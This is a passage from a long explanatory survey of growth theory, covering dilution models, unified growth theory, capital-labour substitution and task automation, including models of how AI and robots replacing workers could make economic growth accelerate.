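Young and several others gave a different explanation for why more researchers did not bring faster growth. A larger market supports more products, and each product needs its own research. If the number of products rises in proportion to population, the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Growth can then continue without population growth, and policy can affect its long-run rate, as in Romer's model.

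Jones tested how much this depends on the number of products rising in exact proportion to population, L, by setting the number of products to L^ψ. With φ = 1 and a fixed share of people in research, the growth rate of each product's technology is proportional to L^(1−ψ). If ψ is 0.9, doubling the population raises that growth rate by 7%, so exponential population growth again makes growth accelerate. If ψ is above 1, research is spread ever more thinly across products, and eventually income per head grows only because the range of products widens, at a rate proportional to population growth. Steady growth of the kind Young wanted therefore requires both ψ and φ to equal 1.

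*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto 2018) is the most serious attempt to do without exact parameter values. In the model, firms invest in improving their own technology, with increasing returns. If the number of firms were fixed, growth would be hyperbolic. But higher profits attract new firms, which take part of the market, and a firm with a smaller market gains less from each improvement. New firms keep entering until the returns to innovation are constant. Growth is therefore steady over a range of parameter values.

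Davidson, who studied the model closely, suspects that the exact value is in the fixed cost each firm pays to operate, which Peretto makes proportional to the firm's level of technology, Z. When Davidson asked, Peretto confirmed that a cost proportional to Z^0.9 would not give exponential growth, and thought the same was probably true of Z^1.1. Growiec also found this plausible, though when Davidson wrote in 2021 nobody had worked through the mathematics. There may still be a good reason for an exponent of exactly 1, since with any other exponent fixed costs might eventually make up either none or all of the cost of production.

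In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) extend the mechanism to decreasing as well as increasing returns. They also estimate the model on data from many countries since the industrial revolution and find increasing returns to the knowledge that firms accumulate. If this is right, only the arrival of new firms has kept growth from accelerating.

A more damaging objection, which Philip Trammell makes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, is that nearly all dilution models make product variety enormously wasteful. They treat larger quantities of existing goods as an adequate replacement for new ones. In these models, if the same researchers work on half as many products, each product improves twice as fast, and growth speeds up without limit as the range keeps shrinking. Any country, or even a single firm, could have tried this. *The Extreme Inefficiency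 of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) puts the gain from returning permanently to early modern product variety at the equivalent of a hundredfold rise in income.

The world is very unlikely to have overlooked a gain of that size. Young's own model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on the same product achieve very little, but the 2026 paper finds this assumption empirically questionable. Product variety may well absorb some research effort, but Jones's explanation that ideas get harder to find is more convincing as the main reason why growth has not accelerated.

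### What slower population growth implies

In these models, research and investment produce steady growth only when an exponent takes one exact value, when the entry of firms offsets increasing returns, or when the number of researchers happens to grow exponentially. Trammell and Korinek therefore describe constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly in the history of the world economy. A century and a half of steady growth is good evidence about the next decade, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which the number of researchers grows differently.

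In Jones's model, that supply is going to slow down. The United Nations expects world population growth to fall much further this century. Income growth held up well while population growth fell, which is consistent with the model because a growing share of people went into research, so the number of researchers kept rising quickly. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that this rising share accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither source can last indefinitely. The share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Davidson also cites a projection, from a 2017 paper by Peter Kruse-Andersen, that income per head will grow only 0.45% a year on average until 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

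Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth. He still gives 2% growth about a 25% chance of continuing until 2100, partly because economists may have missed whatever mechanism keeps growth steady.

The forecast of a slowdown assumes that researchers are people. If machines could do the same research, the effective number of researchers could grow as fast as people built and ran the machines, and it would again rise with output. Davidson finds that semi-endogenous models then predict super-exponential growth for plausible parameter values. Trammell adds that the prediction is more modest if Young was right about steeply diminishing returns. If no number of researchers can improve a given production process faster than some maximum rate, even full automation produces at most double-exponential growth. The growth rate would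 still rise without limit, but perhaps slowly.

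## Unified growth theory and the end of acceleration, 2000 to 2011

Kremer's explanation of the distant past depends on population rising with income, while Jones's explanation of modern growth takes population growth as given. The demographic transition, in which death rates fall and birth rates follow some decades later, came between these two periods. Kremer's fuller model reproduces the transition by assuming, without explaining why, that population growth rises with income up to a point and then declines.

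Around 2000, several economists looked for one set of equations that would produce thousands of years of flat living standards, then an acceleration, then steady modern growth. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor 2005) surveyed the results, and a book of the same title followed in 2011. The best-known of these models is in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2000.

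Galor and Weil start from European records, which show total output growing 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.6% between 1700 and 1820. Population growth accounted for about two thirds of output growth in both periods, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990. They therefore divide history into three regimes. In the Malthusian regime, better technology leads only to more people. In the post-Malthusian regime, income and population growth rise together. In the modern regime, income keeps growing while population growth falls.

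### How parents choose between more children and more schooling

In the model, people produce output from a fixed amount of land and from labour, which counts for more when workers are more skilled. Each child has a single parent, who divides a fixed amount of time between paid work and raising children. The parent cares about their own consumption and about the total income their children will earn, but has to reach a subsistence level of consumption first. A child takes up some of the parent's time, and an educated child takes up more. The number of children per parent is therefore

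n = (time left for children) / (τ + τ_e·e)

where τ is the share of a parent's time that an unschooled child needs, e is the amount of schooling, and τ_e is the extra time per unit of schooling. Parents who are well above subsistence spend a fixed share of their time on children. Poorer parents have to work longer to feed themselves, so they have less time left.

How much schooling parents choose for their children depends on how fast technology is changing, an idea that comes from Theodore Schultz, an economist who studied farming. When methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, so school adds little. When methods change quickly, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and people who can work out new methods for themselves have an advantage. In the model, parents choose no schooling if technology grows more slowly than some threshold.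 Above that threshold, they choose more schooling the faster technology grows, whatever their income.

Some invented numbers show how births can rise and then fall. Suppose an unschooled child takes 20% of a parent's time. A poor parent who needs 80% of their time to earn a subsistence income can raise one child, so population is constant. If wages rise until subsistence takes 70%, the parent can raise 1.5 children, and population grows by half each generation. If progress then becomes fast enough that parents school their children, and each child takes 30% of a parent's time as a result, the number falls back to one, even though the parent is richer than before.

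### From stagnation to steady growth

In the last part of the model, technology grows faster when the workforce has more schooling and when the population is larger. While the population is small, technology improves too slowly for schooling to be worthwhile. Each improvement supports more people, so income per person stays flat, but the slowly growing population gradually speeds up technological progress.

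An economy with an intermediate population has two stable outcomes, slow progress with no schooling and fast progress with a lot of schooling. If it starts with slow progress, it stays there unless a large shock moves it. Once the population is large enough, the slow outcome no longer exists, because progress is fast enough for parents to want some schooling for their children. Educated children speed up progress, which makes schooling more valuable still. The take-off can therefore be abrupt even though its cause built up over thousands of years.

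Births increase at first because higher wages leave parents more time for children. Once income passes the subsistence threshold, further increases no longer raise the number of children, but faster progress keeps raising schooling, so births fall. In the model, measured income per head stays at subsistence throughout the post-Malthusian regime, although in Europe it was already rising. Galor and Weil attribute this mismatch to their simplifying assumption that parents do all the teaching themselves and that this teaching does not count as output.

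The fall in births also steadies growth. The rate of technological progress rises as long as population grows. But faster progress leads parents to have fewer children and give them more schooling. If births fall until each parent has exactly one child, population stops growing and progress continues at a constant rate. If births fall further, population shrinks and progress slows, so parents choose less schooling for their children and births recover.

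This version still needs φ to equal exactly 1, as in the previous section, because otherwise a constant population cannot sustain steady progress. Galor and Weil point out in a footnote that Jones's research equation, with φ below 1, would also give a stable outcome. Technology would then grow in proportion to population growth, and any fall in population growth would slow progress and so raise births again. That would explain steady growth without requiring an exact φ or assuming that population grows exponentially. However, Galor and Weil do not measure how strongly births respond to the pace of progress, which weakens this explanation. Their model's only firm prediction about modern population growth is that it falls once subsistence stops mattering.

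### When more people eventually mean higher incomes

Galor and Weil's model is qualitative. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) quantifies a similar history and makes births depend on the level of income instead of the pace of progress. At low wages, a raise leaves people more to spend on children after they cover subsistence. At high wages, an hour spent on children means giving up a lot of consumption, and people in the model are willing enough to trade one for the other that they have fewer children. Death rates fall throughout. In the fitted version, population growth is about 1% a year at an income of $950 in 1990 dollars, peaks near 1.8% between about $2,800 and $4,500, and drops below 0.8% at $20,000.

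For the loop to raise incomes, technology has to outrun the crowding of land. Jones gives technology an exponent η in production, so Kremer's condition for this becomes

ω < λη/(1−φ)

If the condition fails, technology still improves and population still grows without limit, but income per head settles at a constant level or falls back to subsistence, and no industrial revolution ever occurs. Jones used a land share of one third, with η = 1, λ = 3/4 and φ = 1/2. These values make the right-hand side 1.5, so the condition holds easily.

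With constant parameters, the simulated economy was stagnant for thousands of years and then took off at about the right time, but its population was too high for most of history. To match population exactly, Jones added two kinds of shock. One changes the share of output that goes to inventors, which in the model is also the share of workers doing research. The other temporarily lowers productivity, as a war or plague might. Jones set the inventors' share at 5% for the twentieth century and solved for the earlier values, which were all below 1%.

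Because the shocks were chosen to fit population, fitting population does not test the model. Income is a better test. Simulated income per person is $270 in 25,000 BCE, $326 in the year 1000, $603 in 1900 and $3,116 in 2000. The simulation gets the long flat stretch and the late jump right, but its figure for 2000 is well below the historical estimate of about $5,100 for 1992.

Some of the shocks are hard to believe. Whenever population grew too slowly, Jones's method set the inventors' share to zero and also lowered productivity. So the model has no new ideas between 1100 and 1500, or in the seventeenth century, even though Newton was working then. And because the inventors' share is set to whatever fits population, it would also include the effects of printing, better schools or the scientific method.

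This matters for Jones's main historical result. Between the start of the simulation and the twentieth century, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold. Larger population contributes a factor of 108, the help that earlier ideas give to later ones a factor of 4, and the rising share paid to inventors a factor of 245. Without the twentieth-century increase in that share, the industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later in the simulation. Jones is slightly more cautious in the published abstract than in the working paper, calling better pay for inventors "arguably" the most important factor. The calculation suggests that population alone cannot explain the timing of the industrial revolution, but it is much less certain that the missing factor was property rights.

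The simulated future also depends heavily on φ. World population levels off at a little over 25 billion around 2100, but when Jones lowered φ from 0.5 to 0, it exceeded 250 billion before leveling off. Simulated population growth peaks in 2025, almost sixty years after the actual peak.

### A single step without a loop

A take-off doesn't need feedback between people and ideas. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998, published in 2002) models an economy with two ways of making the same good. Farms use land, labour and a little capital, while factories use labour and more capital but no land. Both technologies improve at fixed rates that nothing in the economy affects, about 0.09% a year for farms and 1.2% for factories.

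At first, factories are too unproductive to run at a profit. Farming improves slowly, population grows 0.3% a year to match, and wages stay constant. Factory technology keeps improving while wages do not rise, so factories eventually become profitable. Workers and capital then move out of farming, and within about three generations less than 1% of them remain there. As land stops mattering, a larger population no longer pushes down wages, and growth in income per head rises to about 2% a year and stays there.

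English history fits the farming half of the model well. Real wages in 1264 were about the same as the average for 1750 to 1800. In the century from 1410, after the Black Death, population was about a third below trend and wages were more than 50% above normal. From 1780 to 1989, output per hour rose 22-fold while population rose fivefold.

But the model assumes much of what it sets out to explain. Factory technology improves at the modern rate for centuries before anyone builds a factory. Hansen and Prescott say their theory doesn't explain why population growth eventually falls. They specify that population growth rises until living standards have doubled, then declines until living standards reach 18 times their starting level. The model still shows that a rise in growth around 1800 isn't enough to establish a feedback loop, because a single switch to a new technology can also make growth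 speed up during the transition and then stop accelerating. In this model, a further rise would require another technology, or faster improvement of the existing one.

### Evidence on why births fell

The mature form of unified growth theory keeps the 2000 model's gradual build-up and sudden take-off. Galor has since also used it to explain inequality between countries, tracing differences in development to forces in the distant past. The theory's Malthusian part has good support, including Ashraf and Galor's comparison of preindustrial countries.

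It is harder to establish that technological progress increased schooling and that schooling reduced births. In England and Wales, people born in the first years of the nineteenth century averaged 2.3 years of school, compared with 5.2 years for those born in the early 1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Fertility peaked in 1871, and annual births per thousand women of childbearing age then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Schooling rose for decades before births fell, as the theory predicts for the post-Malthusian regime. But incomes, wages and survival rose then too, so the timing alone cannot show which of these changes caused the decline.

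There is more direct evidence from India and Prussia. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that the return to schooling rose and more children enrolled during India's green revolution, when new crop varieties spread quickly. Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found a trade-off between schooling and the number of children in Prussian counties in 1849, well before the main decline in births. These studies support separate steps in the theory, but they don't show that the pace of technological change started the fertility decline. Galor and Weil also accept that parts of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled labour. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, compares the theory with other explanations of what triggered the decline.

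Forecasts depend on why births fell. Slower technological progress would eventually raise births again if they fell because technology was changing quickly, but not if they fell because people became rich, as in Jones's model. But to explain why growth stopped accelerating, it is enough that births fell while output kept rising.

### Fewer births or harder research

After the demographic transition, extra output still led to more machines but no longer to more people, so labour was no longer an accumulable input. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 and considers it the main reason acceleration ended.

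The rival explanation is that research became harder. Measurements of American research since the 1930s give a φ of about −2, far below the 0.5 in Jones's simulation. We can compare the two explanations using the condition from the first section, that growth can accelerate by itself only if a 1% rise in output eventually leads to a further rise of more than 1%. The table gives that further rise for both values of φ, using Jones's λ of 3/4, an η of 1 and, where population is fixed, a capital exponent of one third.

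| What responds to higher output | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| People and capital; land share one third | 2.17% | 0.92% |
| People and capital; land share 10% | 2.40% | 1.15% |
| Capital only; research needs only people | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Capital only; capital also has an exponent of one third in research | 0.83% | 0.42% |
| Capital and all research effort | 1.83% | 0.58% |

With a land share of 10%, growth accelerates at either value of φ if population responds to output, but at neither if population is fixed and research needs people. In these cases the outcome depends on whether population responds, as Davidson argues. At a land share of one third, though, the outcome depends on φ even when population responds. With a φ of −2, growth accelerates only if the land share is below a quarter, or below a third if λ is 1.

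Land was losing importance when the acceleration ended. Hansen and Prescott report that American farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870, 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990. At a return of 5% a year, farmland's share of income would have fallen from about 4% to less than 0.5%. Including urban land would raise these figures, and land was scarcer in Europe and Asia. Even so, industrialisation was weakening the constraint from scarce land, the main force that could have stopped a growing population from speeding up growth.

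The last row of the table most strongly supports the rival explanation. If research effort could rise in proportion to output without more people, growth would have accelerated with a φ of 0.5 even after births fell. Something similar happened for much of the twentieth century, because a growing share of the workforce went into research. Suppose technology was growing 1.3% a year and the number of researchers began to grow 4% a year. With a φ of 0.5, technology growth would have risen to 3.3% after 50 years and 5.1% after a century, and eventually approached 6%. With a φ of −2, it would have fallen slowly towards 1%. Explaining the steady growth that rich countries had therefore requires steep diminishing returns to research as well as fewer births.

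But steep diminishing returns alone cannot explain why an earlier acceleration stopped. A constant φ of −2 would not account for the change, and nobody has measured φ for the eighteenth or nineteenth century. If φ did fall around 1900, the fall coincided with a well-documented drop in births. The demographic transition better explains why the feedback loop broke, while diminishing returns explain why growth did not keep rising for another century as the number of researchers increased. Davidson also regards the cause as uncertain, and the comparison between these explanations matters less if growth came in separate jumps, since there may then have been no continuous acceleration to end.

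Even if births had kept responding to income, people could not have multiplied fast enough to produce explosive growth. Historical birth rates have peaked at about 5% of the population a year, according to figures Jones cites. With deaths at 1.5%, population would grow at most 3.5% a year. At a land share of 10%, the same production function then gives long-run output growth of about 4% a year if φ is −2 and 11% if φ is 0.5. A workforce of AI systems could grow without this biological limit.

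## Capital as a substitute for labour, from Solow to Nordhaus

Machines can multiply as fast as people invest in them, and they have done so since the industrial revolution. Growth has still not sped up indefinitely, because most machines need people to run them. How far capital can sustain growth on its own depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

### The constant-elasticity function

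Early growth models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar in effect set σ to zero, so each unit of output took a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour. An economy could keep both fully employed only if its saving rate, its need for capital and the growth of its workforce happened to match. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow removed the need for an exact match by letting firms vary the mix of capital and labour. With a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ is 1, output eventually grows at the same rate as the workforce, whatever the saving rate.

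Solow also noticed an exception. If an economy is productive enough and saves enough, capital and income per worker can rise without limit, even without new technology. One of his examples had a σ of 2. John Pitchford examined how this outcome depends on σ in *Growth and the elasticity of factor substitution*, which first appeared in 1960. A year later Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow introduced the general function that economists now use:

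Y = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The parameter ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and lies between 0 and 1 when σ is above 1, reaching 1 when capital and labour are perfect substitutes. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form with exponents a and 1−a.

### What capital can do without better technology

Suppose the workforce is fixed and capital keeps growing. If σ is below 1, K^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and only the labour term remains:

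Y → (1−a)^(1/ρ)·L

Adding machines cannot push output above this ceiling, which is 1.67 units per worker when a is 0.4 and σ is 0.5. An economy with one unit of capital per worker already produces one unit of output per worker, so unlimited capital would add only 67%.

If σ is above 1, it helps to divide the function by K:

Y/K = (a + (1−a)·(L/K)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As capital accumulates, (L/K)^ρ shrinks towards zero, so output per unit of capital falls towards a^(1/ρ) but never below it. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, which therefore falls towards

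s·a^(1/ρ) − δ

If this is positive, capital grows forever beside a fixed workforce, and output eventually grows at the same rate. Otherwise growth stops.

A σ above 1 is therefore not sufficient for lasting growth. With a = 0.4, σ = 2, a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, ρ is 0.5 and a^(1/ρ) is 0.16, so saving eventually adds only 4% a year to capital while 5% wears out. Growth stops, although an economy that began with one unit of capital per worker would by then produce about 32 times as much as at the start. With perfect substitution, a^(1/ρ) is 0.4, so saving adds 10% a year and growth settles at 5%. For the same a, saving rate and depreciation, growth lasts only if σ is above about 2.3.

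These results depend on a, and a depends on the units used to measure capital and labour. For example, counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes a. Chilarescu (2025) explains in *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* that economists who compare different values of σ therefore usually choose baseline values for capital per worker, income per head and the rate at which one input can replace the other, then calculate a for each σ. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2010) avoid the problem with a production technology whose form does not depend on units.

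The limits can also be rewritten in terms of income shares, which have no units. Capital's share of income is a·(K/Y)^ρ. Solving this for a gives

lowest possible Y/K = (capital's share today)^(1/ρ) × (Y/K today)

For a σ below 1, the ceiling on output is labour's share today, raised to the power 1/ρ, times output today.

Suppose capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output. Even if capital became a perfect substitute for labour from then on, annual output per unit of capital could fall from one third to one ninth. Saving 25% of output would then add 2.8% a year to capital, less than the 5% that wears out, so growth would stop. Perfect substitution keeps the return on capital from falling further, but sustained growth also requires machines to produce enough relative to their cost. With perfect substitution, Trammell and Korinek interpret the productivity of capital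 as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

When the condition holds and technology is fixed, growth may speed up for a while as capital's share of income rises. It then settles at a constant rate, so it is not super-exponential in the long run.

### When technology improves capital, labour or both

Let A_K be technology that makes one machine as useful as several, and A_L technology that does the same for workers. The production function then contains A_K·K and A_L·L instead of K and L. With a fixed workforce, the long-run outcomes are:

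| What improves | σ below 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | Growth settles at the growth rate of A_L | Growth settles at the growth rate of A_L or at s·a^(1/ρ) − δ, whichever is higher |
| Capital only | Growth stops | The growth rate rises exponentially |
| Both | Growth settles at the growth rate of A_L | The growth rate rises exponentially |

When σ is below 1, workers remain the scarce input, so only improvements to labour can raise output indefinitely. Those improvements can come from skills as well as inventions. In Chilarescu's model, a second sector uses capital and skilled people to produce more skills, and the economy grows steadily even in simulations where σ is slightly below 1 in both sectors.

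When σ is above 1 and A_K grows at a constant rate g, the lowest possible output per unit of capital is A_K·a^(1/ρ), which keeps rising. Once labour's contribution is negligible, capital grows at the rate

s·a^(1/ρ)·A_K − δ

Even if this expression is negative at first, A_K eventually makes it positive. The first term then doubles each time A_K doubles. Adding up the growth from time 0 to time t gives

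change in ln K = (s·a^(1/ρ)·A_K(0)/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1) − δ·t

The right-hand side is finite for every t, so growth is double-exponential and there is no singularity.

William Nordhaus developed this case in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which simulates an economy with a fixed workforce, technology that improves only capital, by 10% a year, and a σ of 1.25 between labour and information capital such as computers. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson points out that growth in this simulation accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. This happens because capital's share of income rises, so the same improvement in capital adds more to output each year.

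The table below applies Nordhaus's two values to all capital. It assumes that capital initially earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, that people save 25% of their income, and that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Years from the start | Output growth | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 33% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 47% |
| 40 | 14% | 65% |
| 60 | 31% | 85% |

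With a σ of 0.8 and everything else the same, output could rise only about fivefold before growth stopped. The outcome therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and most estimates put it at or below 1 today. Most of the predictions Nordhaus tested also failed to match recent data. The dates in the table are only illustrative, since buildings and ordinary machines have never improved by anything like 10% a year.

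One reason to doubt that such an acceleration would last is that people might save less as they became richer. Trammell and Korinek show that the return on saving rises too steeply for this to prevent super-exponential growth, unless people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they grow richer.

The other objection is that past technology has mostly improved labour. Trammell and Korinek answer that this is to be expected while labour is scarce, because inventions that relieve the scarcity earn the most. Once machines can replace workers, improving the machines becomes more profitable. This is a reasonable account of what inventors would try to do, but it does not show how fast they would succeed.

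Growth could become hyperbolic if spending more on research also improved technology. By the condition in the first section, growth accelerates when capital's exponent plus η·r exceeds 1. Machines that fully replace labour raise capital's exponent to 1, so any positive r is enough to make growth accelerate, provided that research effort rises with output.

### When machines become worth building

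Machines can become good substitutes for workers without a sudden breakthrough. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, capital can take the form of equipment that people use or of robots that do a person's work. Early on, equipment earns more, so nobody builds robots. The return on equipment is α·Y/K, and a worker's wage is (1−α)·Y/L. A robot that does one person's work is worth building once its price falls below

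((1−α)/α) × capital per worker

With α at one third, the threshold is twice the capital per worker. If each worker uses $200,000 of capital, a robot that replaces one becomes worthwhile when its price falls to $400,000. This assumes that the robot lasts as long as other capital and ignores its energy use. That price is far above the roughly $15,000 at which growth reaches 30% in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, so machines could replace workers profitably for a long time before growth became explosive.

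The threshold also rises as workers get more capital and earn higher wages, so even a robot whose price never fell would eventually be worth building. From then on, general technological progress would make growth super-exponential. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually, provided that someone can build machines that do every kind of work, however expensive they are at first.

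The effect on consumption also depends on what the machines can produce. If machines could build more machines without people, but consumer goods and services still needed labour, capital could grow very fast while consumption lagged. With a Cobb-Douglas function for consumer goods and a capital exponent of one third, 30% annual growth in capital would raise consumption by only 10% a year. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, labour would limit consumption however many machines there were.

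### Land and other fixed inputs

So far output has doubled whenever capital and labour doubled. Solow pointed out that this assumes away scarce land, as if farmers could always clear more wilderness at the same cost. Suppose instead that land has the exponent ω and that machines have replaced labour:

Y = A·K^(1−ω)·(land)^ω

In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output. The growth rate of output, g_Y, is then the growth rate of technology, g_A, plus (1−ω)·g_Y, which gives

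g_Y = g_A/ω

Fixed land keeps growth from accelerating indefinitely and holds it at a constant multiple of g_A. This multiple is larger when land's exponent is smaller.

For example, suppose capital has an exponent of 0.3, labour 0.6 and land 0.1, the workforce is fixed, and technology improves 1% a year. While people do the work, output grows at 1%/0.7, or 1.4% a year. When machines replace them, capital's exponent rises to 0.9, and long-run growth is 1%/0.1, or 10% a year. For output to grow 30% a year, technology would have to improve 3% a year, or 1.5% if land's exponent were 0.05.

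Growth would approach 10% slowly, because diminishing returns are weak when the exponents sum to 0.9. If output per unit of capital starts at its old steady level and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 4.8% after 50 years and 6.9% after a century. The growth rate would rise throughout that time, and it would be hard to tell from the data whether it would ever stop rising.

The result also depends on technology improving at a fixed rate. If research effort rises with output and η is 1, growth accelerates when 0.9 + r exceeds 1, a condition that the American estimate of 0.32 for r meets. A fixed factor with a small share of income therefore prevents super-exponential growth only if more output does not speed up technological progress.

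A stricter limit applies if other inputs cannot easily replace natural resources, which then take a growing share of income and eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that share is not visibly rising. People also use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the earth in sunlight. But at 30% growth, output would rise 5,000-fold in about 32 years. If energy use kept pace with output, this margin would allow explosive growth for only a few decades.

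### Hanson's jump from 4% to 45%

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, estimated what would happen if computers took over human work. He made two assumptions in order to keep the estimate conservative. Technology improves at fixed rates, and doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. Computers differ from other capital because their price falls quickly. With k as the exponent of other capital, m that of computers, h that of human labour, and p the rate at which computer prices fall, steady growth is

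g_Y = (g_A + h·n + m·p)/(1 − k − m)

Hanson set k at 0.5, h at 0.25 and m at 0.02. He assumed that general technology improves 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. With these values, the economy grows 4.3% a year. When computers become cheap enough to do people's jobs, labour's exponent is added to that of computers, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27. Growth then jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

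Nearly all of this increase depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If prices stopped falling when machines took over, the same equation would give 4.3%, the old rate. If they fell 5% a year, growth would be about 10%. The three exponents sum to 0.77, so the missing 0.23 acts like a fixed factor more than twice as important as the land in the example above. Hanson's result therefore comes mainly from applying the rapid progress of computers to a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth.

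Some customers may insist on human service. If jobs that only people can do keep an exponent of 0.05, growth is 31% a year and output doubles every 27 months. The slowdown is mild because the Cobb-Douglas form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human services and everything else. With a lower elasticity, human services could limit growth in the whole economy.

Hanson also let computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. For computers to go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters, the number of computers per person has to rise 27-fold. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, this takes about four years. It would take longer if people's advantage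 varied more between jobs.

In these versions, growth moves from one steady rate to a higher one. Hanson tried a variant in which people learn from experience, so that more production improves technology and lowers computer prices. In that variant, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 and raising that of computers by the same amount cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If labour's exponent falls to 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating.

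This extreme sensitivity is a reason to distrust the chosen values. Labour's share of income has fallen in many countries since the 1980s without any sign of this effect, although not all of the share that workers lost went to computers. The variant does show that a rise in steady growth can turn into super-exponential growth when technology responds to output.

### Physical action and instructions

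A single σ between capital and labour treats a bulldozer and a computer program as the same kind of input. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide inputs differently. Any production needs physical action, which they call hardware, and instructions for it, which they call software. Muscles, machines and computing power provide the hardware, while human thinking and computer programs provide the software:

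Y = F(hardware, software)

Within each group, people and machines can replace each other. But the two groups, hardware and software, are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, because production requires both actions and instructions.

Growth still depended on people after two centuries of machinery because machines replaced human muscle, but all instructions came from human brains until computers arrived. Capital and labour therefore remained complements overall, and more machines increased the demand for people who could direct them. Growiec and colleagues argue that the industrial revolution so provides no evidence about what happens when machines take over thinking as well.

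If programs could do all cognitive work, people could copy them at almost no cost until they filled the available computers. Software would then be proportional to computing power. Investment can increase both computers and other machines, so doubling capital would double hardware and software, and therefore output. Growth could continue without more workers even though hardware and software remained complements. It would still require a condition like s·a^(1/ρ) > δ, because the machines must produce enough to replace themselves.

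Growiec and colleagues measured both groups in American data from 1968 to 2019. Machines provided a growing share of physical action and programs a growing share of instructions, and software as a whole grew faster than hardware. Better-educated workers contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. These estimates depend on an assumed rate of improvement in software and on a division of each job into physical and mental work. The data support the idea that computers have been taking over instructions, but they cannot show whether there will still be cognitive work that computers can't do.

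The researchers still expect full automation, and expect it to make growth about ten times as fast as it is today. They note that computing power, data and bandwidth double every two or three years, while world output takes 20 to 30. But this speed would not carry over directly to output. With an elasticity below 1, physical action limits output however much software there is, and factories, vehicles and robots have never multiplied as quickly as computations.

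The framework also limits technological progress to software. Better algorithms could then raise growth only until hardware became the scarce input. After that, growth would settle at a rate that depends on saving and the hardware's productivity. For the growth rate to keep rising, technology would have to improve the physical machines too.

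## Automating tasks in production and research, 1998 to 2021

Machines have taken over human work one task at a time, first spinning, then hauling, then arithmetic, while people kept doing the rest. A growth model with a single elasticity of substitution between all capital and all labour leaves this out. Joseph Zeira built task-by-task automation into a growth model in his 1998 article "Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth", and other economists later applied the idea to research.

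### Zeira's tasks

In its simplest form, Zeira's model makes output from m different tasks:

Y = A·X1^a1·X2^a2·…·Xm^am

X1 to Xm are the amounts of each task, and the exponents add up to 1. One unit of labour does one unit of any task. Once inventors have automated a task, one unit of capital can do it instead. If firms divide workers and machines among the tasks as productively as they can, the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to the Cobb-Douglas form Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). Here α is the automated share f, which is the sum of the exponents on the tasks that machines do.

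Automating a fraction of labour's tasks therefore moves the same fraction of labour's exponent to capital. If α is one third, labour's exponent is two thirds, so automating half of labour's tasks raises α to two thirds. As in Jones's model, income per head grows in the long run at the growth rate of technology divided by 1−α. With technology improving 1.33% a year, this automation would raise growth from 2% to 4%. At an α of 0.9, growth would be 13%.

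Firms have been automating for two hundred years, so according to the model, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should have climbed throughout. But in the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep α constant. Trammell and Korinek explain why the two rates might stay close. If automation gets too far ahead of new tasks, there is too little capital to do all the tasks machines could do, so automating one more earns nothing. If new tasks get ahead, capital is crowded into a few old ones, and automation earns good returns. But this balance depends on machines being unable to do the new tasks. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

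### Continuing automation with steady growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), found another way to fit the record, with a fixed list of tasks. They assumed that tasks are complements, so that the elasticity θ between them is below 1. The tasks that people still do are then weak links. If θ is 0.5 and all tasks matter equally, output is

Y = A / (f²/K + (1−f)²/L)

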